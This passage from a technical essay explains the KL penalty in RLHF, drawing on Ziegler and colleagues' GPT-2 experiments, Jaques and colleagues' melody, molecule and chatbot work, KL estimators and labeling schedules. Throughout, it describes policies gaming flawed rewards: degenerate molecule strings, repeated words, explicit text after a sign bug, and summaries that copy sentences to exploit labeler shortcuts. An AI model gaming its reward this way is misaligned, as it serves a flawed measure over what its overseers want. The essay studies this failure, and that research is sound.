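The argument is weak where it infers a small C from a limited divergence. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one response becomes enormously more likely. By the paper's formula, a policy only 2 nats from the reference policy could give a 10% chance to a response that was exp(2/0.1), or about 500 million, times less likely under the reference policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that C is reasonably small. The limit on divergence can also be very loose. If scores ran from −3 to 3, the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries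 would guarantee only that the policy stayed within 200 nats, compared with about 6 nats for choosing the best of a thousand responses.

The argument does help explain why labels on an untrained Atari agent failed. Random play produces any particular sequence of 25 moves, the length of one clip, about once in 10^31 tries. This exaggerates the gap, because many sequences amount to the same play, but random moves still almost never produce skilled play.

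Song and colleagues also tested adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh, unlabeled responses, to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on labeled pairs without a separate reward model or fresh responses. Its built-in penalty acts only on the labeled responses, so probability can drift to responses that nobody compared. For Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the added penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 nats to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 50.5%, without new human labels. The experiment did not include a version with new labels, so relabeling might have helped more.

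### What the starting model makes hard to learn

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Recent experiments on this limit mostly use tasks with automatically checked answers. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce a movie quote, rewarding only exact matches. A model that produced the quote 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.48% reached 10%, and one that did not produce it in 10,000 samples never learned it.

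Partial credit improved the results. With a reward for getting close to the quote, the model that started at 0.48% reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model started at 4% correct and reached 10% with all-or-nothing rewards, but 92% with credit for intermediate steps. A reward model trained on human preferences also gives graded scores, so it may lead a policy toward responses the policy rarely wrote, though the reward model's scores are least reliable on those responses.

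Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at a problem. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine the two. Qu (2026), who reviews evidence on both sides in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the outcome depends on whether the starting model has the component skills and ever produces a complete solution. In experiments with three small models, some could perform every step reliably but failed to improve because they never sampled a full solution. A modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions made reinforcement learning work. SFT can do the same for RLHF by making good responses common enough to reinforce.

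Theoretical work also ties success to the starting model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that sampling many responses and choosing the best one works only if pretraining has made good responses likely enough. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that improving significantly on the base model takes exponentially many reward evaluations in the worst case.

Training can also erase the advantage of a good starting policy, even with a KL penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Average reward rises during training because the policy moves toward responses that are good but not the best, while the best response becomes exponentially rare and takes exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty weak enough to let the policy reach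 the best response is also too weak to prevent this loss. The problem is designed as a worst case, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

Huang and colleagues propose periodically resetting the reference policy to the latest trained policy. Each round can then use a strong penalty, while the policy can still move far from where it started over many rounds. Their analysis assumes the reward is correct. With a frozen reward model, each reset would also allow the policy to move further from the responses that people labeled.

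## How the KL penalty works

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from two earlier papers led by Natasha Jaques, one on networks that write melodies and one on chatbots. In both, the researchers had a pretrained network and a reward they did not fully trust. They used the penalty to keep what the network had learned from data while the reward changed part of its behavior.

### Melodies, molecules and chat

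In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues tried to improve the melodies written by a network they had trained to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They considered these rules an incomplete measure of good music, so they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalized the one being trained on the reward for diverging from it.

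The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a given policy. Earlier methods kept the agent close to its own previous policy or to uniformly random behavior. Jaques and colleagues kept it close to a pretrained network instead.

The excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. Another network, trained on the rules alone without the penalty, drifted so far that the original network gave its notes a typical probability of about 1 in 38, the same as random choice among the 38 possible actions.

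They then applied the method to drug-like molecules, which chemists can write as strings of letters. The network learned to exploit the reward by writing only "N", the code for ammonia, or a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC...". The researchers added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer carbon chains, than any in the training data. Even then, the network tended to write simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. A KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit that the reference policy already produces often, and the paper partly attributes the result to the pretrained network having assigned carbon a high probability.

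*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) addresses a different problem: how to train a new chatbot on a fixed batch of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 existing chatbots before letting it talk to anyone. Its algorithm, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring and favors the word with the highest estimate. Estimates for words that are rare in the batch are noisy, so choosing the highest one tends to select an estimate that is too high. A vocabulary of 20,000 words makes such errors more likely. The chatbot can't discover them by trying the words, because it learns only from the fixed batch.

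The researchers thought that asking people to rate conversations by pressing buttons would not scale, so they computed a reward from the conversations themselves. It included the user's sentiment, the length of the chat, laughter (the number of times the user typed "ha") and whether the chatbot asked questions. Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences that were more cheerful and polite than before.

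People who chatted with the systems rated them on five seven-point scales. The totals averaged 14.0 to 14.7 for the versions with a KL penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 for those without. However, the versions with a penalty did not get better quality ratings than the pretrained model they started from. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the rewards they used did not capture everything that makes a good conversation.

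The chatbot could not collect new data during training, much like a policy trained against a frozen reward model. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty a few months later in a system that did collect new labels.

### The penalized reward

For a prompt x and a response y, Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, ρ(y | x) is the reference policy's probability for the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

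A response loses 0.69β points if the current policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to give it, and 6.9β points if the current policy is a thousand times as likely. A response that the current policy is less likely to give than the reference policy gets a bonus, because the logarithm of the probability ratio is negative. The average deduction over the current policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

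Computing the deduction requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to the response. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. If training has made the first token of a three-token response twice as likely, left the second unchanged and made the third four times as likely, the terms are 0.69, 0 and 1.39. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the penalty over the tokens. This gives the training algorithm information about which tokens departed from the reference policy, although the score covers the whole response.

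The number β sets how many reward points the policy loses per nat of divergence. Its effect depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore scaled the reward model so that the scores of the reference policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.03, a summary that is 22,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy (10 nats) loses 0.3 points. The scores of ordinary summaries typically differ by more than that, so a policy can easily make up the loss with a higher-scoring summary.

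Ziegler and colleagues list three purposes for the penalty:

- It acts as an entropy bonus. The deduction contains the term −β log π(y | x), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses.
- It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range in which the reward model is valid.
- In the two writing-style tasks, it is part of the definition of the task. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

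The second purpose exists only because the reward model makes mistakes. The third would remain even if the reward model measured happiness perfectly, because the happiest possible text might not make sense or continue the story.

### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues give and Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF derives. For a single prompt, training tries to maximize the average, over the policy's responses, of

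r(y) − β × log(π(y) / ρ(y))

Since r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), the score can move inside the logarithm:

−β × log( π(y) / (ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator has one value for each response, but these values do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this distribution, the average that training maximizes becomes

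β × log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The policy can't change the first term, because Z depends only on the reference policy, the scores and β. The second term subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*.

To get the best policy, take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Comparing two responses removes Z:

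π\*(A) / π\*(B) = (ρ(A) / ρ(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Only differences between the responses' scores affect the best policy, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. When the penalty weight β is very large, the best policy is almost the same as the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the best policy gives nearly all its probability to the highest-scoring response.

### An exploit that starts at one in a million

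Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The ordinary one has a reference probability of about 0.9 and a score of 1. A better one has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 2. The last is nonsense that the reward model badly overrates. It has a probability of 0.000001 and a score of 10. The formula gives these best policies:

| | Ordinary response | Better response | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
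| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| β = 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.008% |
| β = 1 | 76.3% | 23.0% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

At β = 1, multiplying the exploit's reference probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, still leaves it rare. At β = 0.5, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, and the exploit becomes much more likely than the ordinary response. This abrupt change happens around β = 0.66, where the two are equally likely. The exploit scores 9 points higher, but its reference probability is lower by a factor of 900,000, or 13.7 nats, and 9 divided by 13.7 is about 0.66.

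The penalty's protection therefore depends on how rare an exploit is relative to how much the reward model overrates it. Making the exploit ten times rarer has the same effect as lowering its score by 2.3β. If the exploit had started at one in a billion, it would have reached only about 4% at β = 0.5. The penalty resists common exploits much less, as with the carbon chains. GPT-2 also sometimes copied sentences from the source text before any fine-tuning, so the penalty did not strongly discourage the wholesale copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summaries.

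A stronger penalty also limits legitimate improvement. Without the exploit, the better response would rise to 45% at β = 0.5, but only to 23% at β = 1, which keeps the exploit below 1%. The penalty depends only on a response's probabilities under the two policies, not on whether a rare response is brilliant or nonsense.

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. Ziegler and colleagues compared trained policies with this ideal, using a small GPT-2 model and the product-review classifier as a known reward. They estimated the ideal by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). After the usual two million training continuations, the policies fell well short of the best achievable reward, though longer training closed most of the gap.

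A policy that falls short of the ideal may also miss the exploits the ideal policy would use. The reference policy would produce the one-in-a-million exploit about twice in two million responses, so a short run might end before the policy learned it, even at a β that wouldn't prevent it in a longer run. But a policy can often reach an exploit in small steps, such as adding one more cheerful word at a time, without having to find the whole exploit at once.

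### Choosing β, or choosing a distance

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they chose the divergence instead and let an automatic controller adjust β during training:

e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

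The target was 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Suppose β is 0.05 and the policy is at 11 nats when the target is 10. The error e is 0.1, so β rises by 1% to 0.0505. At 15 nats, the error would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.051. At that rate, doubling β takes 35 updates in a row.

The controller adjusts β in both directions, so if the policy is closer than 10 nats, β falls and the policy can move further away. The target is therefore a distance the policy is meant to reach, and it doesn't specify which responses should change. In the example with three responses, the best policy at exactly 10 nats gives the exploit about three-quarters of the probability. A target that keeps the policy fluent in one task may still allow a large shift toward an exploit in another.

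### Training without the penalty

When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from the experiment with the review classifier, the policy wrote the same thing whatever the story was about. Three excerpts were about a woman's love for a man, an argument about a dress, and whether someone had been aboard an aircraft that exploded, and the policy continued each one with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

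The repetition is what the formula implies when β is zero, since the best policy then picks the highest-scoring response and nothing rewards variety. The choice of words reflects the classifier, which was trained on real product reviews and had probably never seen a string like this. The earlier experiment with an entropy bonus showed that rewarding variety alone does not fix the problem. The text has to be plausible under a model trained on English.

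### A reversed sign

A bug in the same project showed that the penalty has little to do with quality. The researchers introduced it while reorganizing their code, and it flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally make the policy write incoherent text, because the penalty would be reversed too and would reward the policy for moving away from GPT-2. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, which canceled the reversal, so training still pulled the policy toward natural language.

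The paper does not give the arithmetic, but one plausible reading is that two sign reversals were combined. Reversing only the penalty changes r − β log(π/ρ) to r + β log(π/ρ). Reversing that whole expression gives −r − β log(π/ρ), which restores the penalty but leaves the score r negated. The best policy is then proportional to ρ × exp(−r/β), which favors fluent text with the lowest scores.

The labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if cheerful. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggest giving labelers something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

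The penalty kept the text fluent throughout, but it had no effect on whether the content was acceptable, because GPT-2 had learned from web text that included explicit material. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary mistakes in a reward model. Confining a policy to a smaller region does not stop it from maximizing a flawed reward, and the paper calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge".

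### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that the penalty is more than a practical fix. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, the probability of each possibility before any evidence. It multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for the best policy has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π\* as the updated distribution, or posterior.

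Training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by adjusting a model until its distribution is as close as possible to the target. In the derivation above, this means minimizing KL(π, π\*), the only term that training can reduce.

Korbak and colleagues think that ordinary reinforcement learning has the wrong goal for language models. It looks for the best action, so a policy that always gives the same response can be optimal. They call this distribution collapse. Even with a perfect reward model, the best policy without a penalty would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or share it among responses that tie. A language model is supposed to produce a range of text, so they prefer to define the whole distribution they want and then approximate it.

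Their view helps distinguish two kinds of failure. In the experiment where policies fell short of the best achievable reward, the target was fine but training had not reached it, so a better training algorithm would help. In the example with three responses at β = 0.5, the target itself is wrong. A perfectly trained policy would produce nonsense 98% of the time, so a better training algorithm would do harm.

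The Bayesian view does not make the reward model's scores more reliable or determine what β should be. The smaller β is, the more heavily the scores count as evidence, so choosing it well requires knowing how far to trust the reward model on responses that people have not labeled.

Whether variety should come from the reference policy is also debatable. Developers could reward variety directly when users want it, and a policy that always gives the same correct answer to a sum is fine. Staying close to web text is an indirect way to get either variety or correctness. The reference policy is easier to justify when nobody can write a reward that covers everything people want from the text, as in the writing-style tasks.

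The penalty does little to preserve variety, because the KL divergence grows little when a policy stops producing common responses. At a β of 0.03, a policy that drops half of the reference policy's responses (by probability) and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest receives a penalty of about 0.02 points.

### Other limits on how far the policy moves

In practical terms, the penalty can be seen as one of several ways to keep a policy from changing too much. PPO already limits how much each update changes the policy. A carefully tuned PPO run that changes the policy only a little overall might not need the penalty, because the reward model would still be scoring text similar to its training data at the end of the run.

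PPO's limit on how far each update moves the policy may be enough for short runs, but it was not enough for Ziegler and colleagues, whose policy ended up repeating words when they removed the KL penalty. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues treat the two limits as solving separate problems. The penalty toward the supervised model discourages the policy from exploiting the reward, while the limit relative to the current policy keeps updates stable. They note that using both creates a trade-off that researchers have rarely examined, and propose a single training objective that balances the two.

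Reinforcement learning may also tend to keep a policy close to its starting point. Lambert describes a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) that when many policies would solve a new task, training on a policy's own samples favors those with a small KL divergence from the original. The repeated words show that this tendency is not enough to keep the policy close when the highest-scoring policies are far from the original.

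Some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty altogether. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives examples, including a run that used PPO to improve reasoning with rewards computed by fixed rules. Such rules can check whether a mathematical answer is right, however unusual the text that leads to it. With no learned reward model for the policy to push outside its valid range, the second of the three purposes largely disappears. Lambert reports that a KL penalty toward a reference policy was still the most popular form of restraint in 2026 where people's preferences define the reward.

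The KL penalty acts only on the prompts that developers use in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly constrain the model on other prompts. InstructGPT lost some ability on public language benchmarks, so its developers added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting text from its pretraining data.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

The KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses. There are far too many to compute it exactly, so developers estimate it from the responses the policy generates. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 found that some popular estimates produce the wrong training signal, even though they are correct on average.

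The simplest estimate, k1, is the logarithm in Ziegler and colleagues' formula. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single response even though the divergence can't be. Another estimate, k3, is never negative and usually varies less. Written with δ for the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's, the common estimates are

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ × (log δ)²

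k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

Developers also choose whether to subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm directly minimizes. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, adds the k3 estimate to the loss.

The two placements differ because a small change to the policy affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. Adding the estimate to the loss accounts only for the first effect, which is zero on average for k1. Suppose a policy says "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and training raises the probability of "yes" by a tiny amount ε. The log-probability of "yes" rises by ε/0.9, and that of "no" falls by ε/0.1. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, the changes are ε and −ε, which cancel.

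So k1 in the loss only adds noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that it does not pull the policy toward the reference policy. They trained a small mathematics model this way with a β of 0.5, and the results were almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward instead accounts for the second effect. The first effect is zero for k1, so this gives the correct gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the model's parameters.

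Liu and colleagues also show that k2 in the loss gives the same gradient on average as k1 in the reward, provided the responses come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about k2 and finds that k3 in the loss gives a biased gradient.

The error in k3 is largest where the penalty matters most. The correct pull on a response is proportional to log(π/ρ), but using k3 in the loss makes it proportional to 1 − ρ/π. For a response that has become twice as likely, the two values differ modestly, at 0.69 and 0.5. The exploit in the earlier β = 1 example had become about 6,900 times as likely, so the correct value is 8.8, but k3 gives just under 1, its upper limit. When a response has become less likely, k3 makes the pull too strong. For one that has become a hundred times less likely, it gives −99 instead of −4.6.

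In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems, with rewards based on automatic checks of the answers.

| | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct gradient; stable training | No pull on average; unstable at some values of β |
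| k3 | Biased gradient; partial or complete collapse at every β tested | Biased gradient; stable, but lower scores than k1 in the reward |

With a β of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 64% of a set of test problems with k1 in the reward and 61% with k3 in the loss. On college physics questions, which it had not trained on, the scores were 51% and 43%. Shah and colleagues suggest that k3 in the loss stays stable because its gradient matches that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which discourages the policy from dropping things the reference policy would say.

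Other experiments used responses from an older version of the policy, a common way to save time on large runs. Training became unstable without a penalty, and adding one in either of the two stable arrangements fixed this. The penalty can therefore be useful even when the reward is accurate. But because these experiments rewarded checked answers, they don't show how much the choice of estimate affects exploitation of a reward model.

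The faulty versions came into use after the systems of 2019 to 2022. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted k1 from the reward, as did the InstructGPT team. This gave both groups the correct gradient years before anyone compared the alternatives.

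## The 2019 experiment that used both

Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with new labels on the policy's own responses. Every main run used the penalty, but the researchers varied when people gave the labels. In most summarization runs, people labeled responses throughout training. In others, they labeled only the original model's responses, before training began. Comparing these runs indicates what new labels add when the penalty is already in place.

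### How labels reached the reward model

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For the two writing-style tasks, the researchers first trained it further on a collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens to continue. For summaries, they gave it up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or news article. It generated two million responses per task during training.

Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, chose the best of four responses. Reading a news article takes time, and showing four summaries instead of two spreads that cost over more of them. The predicted chance that a person picks response 1 extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

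exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

If one response scores 2 and the other three score 1, people should pick the high scorer about 48% of the time.

With continuous relabeling, the number of labels the system required before the policy wrote response n was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the final total, at most 60,000. Labeling slowed steadily to nothing by the end of the run, and half of the labels collected during training came in its first 29%. If people fell behind, the policy stopped training until they caught up. Setting N₀ equal to N gives the runs with one-time labels.

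The researchers trained the reward model once before the policy began learning and 19 times during the run, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had updated their Atari reward models 500 times in a run. They spaced the retrainings evenly by number of labels, so these also came mostly early. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a random final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The reward model stayed fixed between one retraining and the next, while the policy wrote about 100,000 responses on average.

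Some questions mixed two responses from the current policy with two from the original model. The researchers used the answers to measure progress and also added them to the reward model's training data.

### No gain on writing style

Collecting labels continuously made no measurable difference on the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with 5,000 continuous labels to policies trained with 5,000 labels collected before training. They used 1,024 book excerpts, and three labelers voted on each. For positive continuations, the vote split 50% to 50%. For vivid descriptions, the policy with continuous labels won 52% to 48%. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

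Human labels were still valuable. In 77% of comparisons, labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 labels collected once to one trained on the product-review classifier. The researchers suggest that when labels were collected didn't matter because the tasks needed little data, and cite earlier evidence that language models can learn to recognize sentiment from few labeled examples.

### A gain on summaries

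Continuous labels did better for summaries. The table gives the share of 1,024 posts or articles on which labelers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 continuous labels over each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with 60,000 one-time labels | 64% | 65% |
| Policy with 30,000 continuous labels | 40% | 62% |
| Policy with 15,000 continuous labels | 79% | 47% |
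| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the comparison with one-time labels on Reddit posts and doesn't explain the difference. The 71% may come from another evaluation, or it may be a mistake, since 71% is also the share of sentences this policy copied from Reddit posts. Both figures favor continuous labeling by a wide margin.

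OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's announcement of the work, describes the policy with one-time labels as performing poorly on summaries, and the paper notes that its summaries were often inaccurate. But its scores did not collapse as the Atari agents' did in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. On ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, it still improved on GPT-2:

| Average ROUGE score | Reddit posts | News articles |
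|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| 60,000 one-time labels | 11.1 | 25.6 |
| 60,000 continuous labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |

These averages are more informative than ROUGE scores for single summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found correlations of only about 0.3, but notes that ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems, which is how the table uses it.

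### How much of the gain could be noise

Ziegler and colleagues caution that the three-point ROUGE gap on news articles may be largely noise. Results varied considerably from run to run, and repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

The paper's other results support this caution. On news articles, the policies with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 continuous labels scored 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7. The policy with the fewest labels did best, and scores differed by up to 2.6 points under the same kind of schedule.

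The human votes were erratic too. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Doubling the number of labels should not make a policy worse, so this result probably reflects chance differences between runs. Continuous labels beat one-time labels by only slightly more, 64% to 36%, so chance could explain that win too. The similar margin on both datasets makes this less likely, though two datasets are limited evidence.

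The comparison also put one-time labels at a disadvantage. Labeling everything before training gives labelers time to work slowly and developers time to check the results. But the researchers initially expected continuous labeling to be crucial, so they collected the one-time labels through the fast-turnaround system built for it. Those labels therefore had the quality problems of continuous labeling without its benefit, and the experiment didn't test how well carefully checked one-time labels would have worked.

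The difference between the style and summarization results may have another cause. In the style tasks, the researchers adjusted β to keep the policy near a chosen KL divergence, but for summaries they fixed β. If the summarization policies moved further from GPT-2, there would have been more errors to correct with fresh labels, regardless of how difficult the task was.

### The smart copiers

Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying because the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source (71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles).

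"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls its summarization policies "smart copiers" because they selected which text to copy. On news articles, 78% of summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1% did when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". GPT-2 also avoided copying those openings before any fine-tuning, so the reward model may have learned little more than to score copied sentences highly.

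Labelers preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences, to the trained policy on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles. They preferred it to the human-written summaries on 97% and 89%.

The written instructions told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. According to OpenAI, the labelers likely used the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it," which let them work quickly. The researchers disagreed with the labelers' choices because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

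As with the simulated robot hand in 2017, new labels could not correct the problem because the labels were wrong by the researchers' standard. Each round of labels reinforced the policy's copying.

The KL penalty did little to stop the copying either. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-2 copied about 4% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and about 8% in its summaries of news articles. Raising the Reddit rate from 4% to 71%, with nothing else about the policy changed, adds about 1.75 nats of divergence per sentence. At a β of 0.03, that adds a penalty of about 0.16 points for a three-sentence summary. For news articles, where copying rose more and β was 0.1, the penalty is about 0.7 points. The scores of GPT-2's own summaries had a standard deviation of 1, so a moderately higher score for copying was enough to outweigh the penalty.

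The copying also complicates the comparison of label timing, because Scale's labelers supplied both the training labels and the final votes. The researchers call such an evaluation "perilous" because it tests whether a policy satisfies the labelers, not whether they judged well. The policy with one-time labels made frequent factual errors, which suggests it copied less. If so, part of the advantage of continuous labels came from the policy learning the labelers' shortcut more thoroughly. Some of the gain was probably real, though, since the researchers checked the copied summaries themselves and found nearly all of them accurate.

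### How often people agreed

After collecting the data, the researchers measured how often two people chose the same response out of four. They used a sample of 100 questions that five labelers had each answered, and two of the researchers also answered every question.

| Pair | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
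| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix lists those figures as agreement between labelers. The appendix is probably right, since it breaks down all the pairs and gives margins of error.

On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the authors. This could happen if many labelers followed a rule that the authors did not, such as choosing copied text. The agreement rates are weak evidence of such a rule, because the margins of error are wide and the sample included only GPT-2's own summaries, which seldom copied text.

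If most labelers did share such a rule, collecting more labels would not help, because averaging cancels only the mistakes that people make independently.

Even Ziegler and colleagues disagreed with each other nearly 40% of the time, which they attribute to the task. One summary may be accurate but omit the main point, while another covers everything but contains an error, and people can honestly disagree about which is worse. They suggest asking people to describe or correct a summary's problems instead, because people who disagree about which problem is worse may still agree that both exist.

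### Three complaints about continuous labeling

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they had needed to collect labels continuously to get their best summaries, but they gave three reasons for planning to stop.

One problem was the complexity of the software. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training ran together in a distributed system, which slowed development, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

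Continuous relabeling also made machine-learning experiments difficult, since researchers could not easily change one part of the system at a time. To find a fault, they often had to switch temporarily to labels collected once, for instance by training a reward model separately. They then returned to continuous relabeling until the next problem.

The researchers also had trouble with label quality. According to OpenAI, labelers typically had to return their answers about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the responses. Scale screened its freelancers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. By the time a freelancer had failed enough of these, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The researchers often noticed declines in quality only after a run had finished.

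The changing policy also undermined the screening. The test questions used responses from the original model, so at the start of training they looked just like the real questions. As the policy changed, labelers could in principle recognize the test questions and take more care over them.

In an earlier version of the system, labelers rated responses from 1 to 10. Their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the policy's newer responses, so a 7 late in the run did not mean the same as a 7 at the start. Choosing the best of four responses avoids this problem because it requires no fixed scale.

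The researchers considered data quality the main limit on their results and thought continuous collection had made it worse. They blamed the difficulty of quality control for their failure to notice and penalize copying. That difficulty explains why the problem lasted, but not why labelers preferred copied text. Slower labeling under the same instructions might have produced the same preference.

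As a middle ground, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposed labeling in batches, first of the original model's responses and then of each newly trained policy's. Labelers could take much longer over each batch, and developers could test the reward model on its own. Because human labels are expensive, the total would stay small enough for developers to keep retraining the reward model from scratch on all of them.

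The paper contains no test of batched labeling, but it cites an earlier study of dialogue systems in which batched and continuous training performed similarly in simulation. Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, adopted batched labeling a year later.

None of the three complaints was that fresh labels had become unnecessary, and the argument for batches does not mention the KL penalty.

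### Four combinations of labels and penalty

The papers from 2017 to 2020 cover all four combinations of label timing and KL penalty, but on different tasks.

| | No KL penalty toward a pretrained policy | KL penalty toward a pretrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| New labels during policy training | Christiano and colleagues: Atari and robots. Ibarz and colleagues: Atari, with human demonstrations | Ziegler and colleagues: main summarization runs and some style runs |
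| Reward fixed during policy training | Christiano and colleagues: labels only at the start. Ibarz and colleagues: frozen reward models. Jaques and colleagues: chatbots without the penalty | Ziegler and colleagues: one-time labels. Stiennon and colleagues: batches of labels. Jaques and colleagues: chatbots with the penalty |

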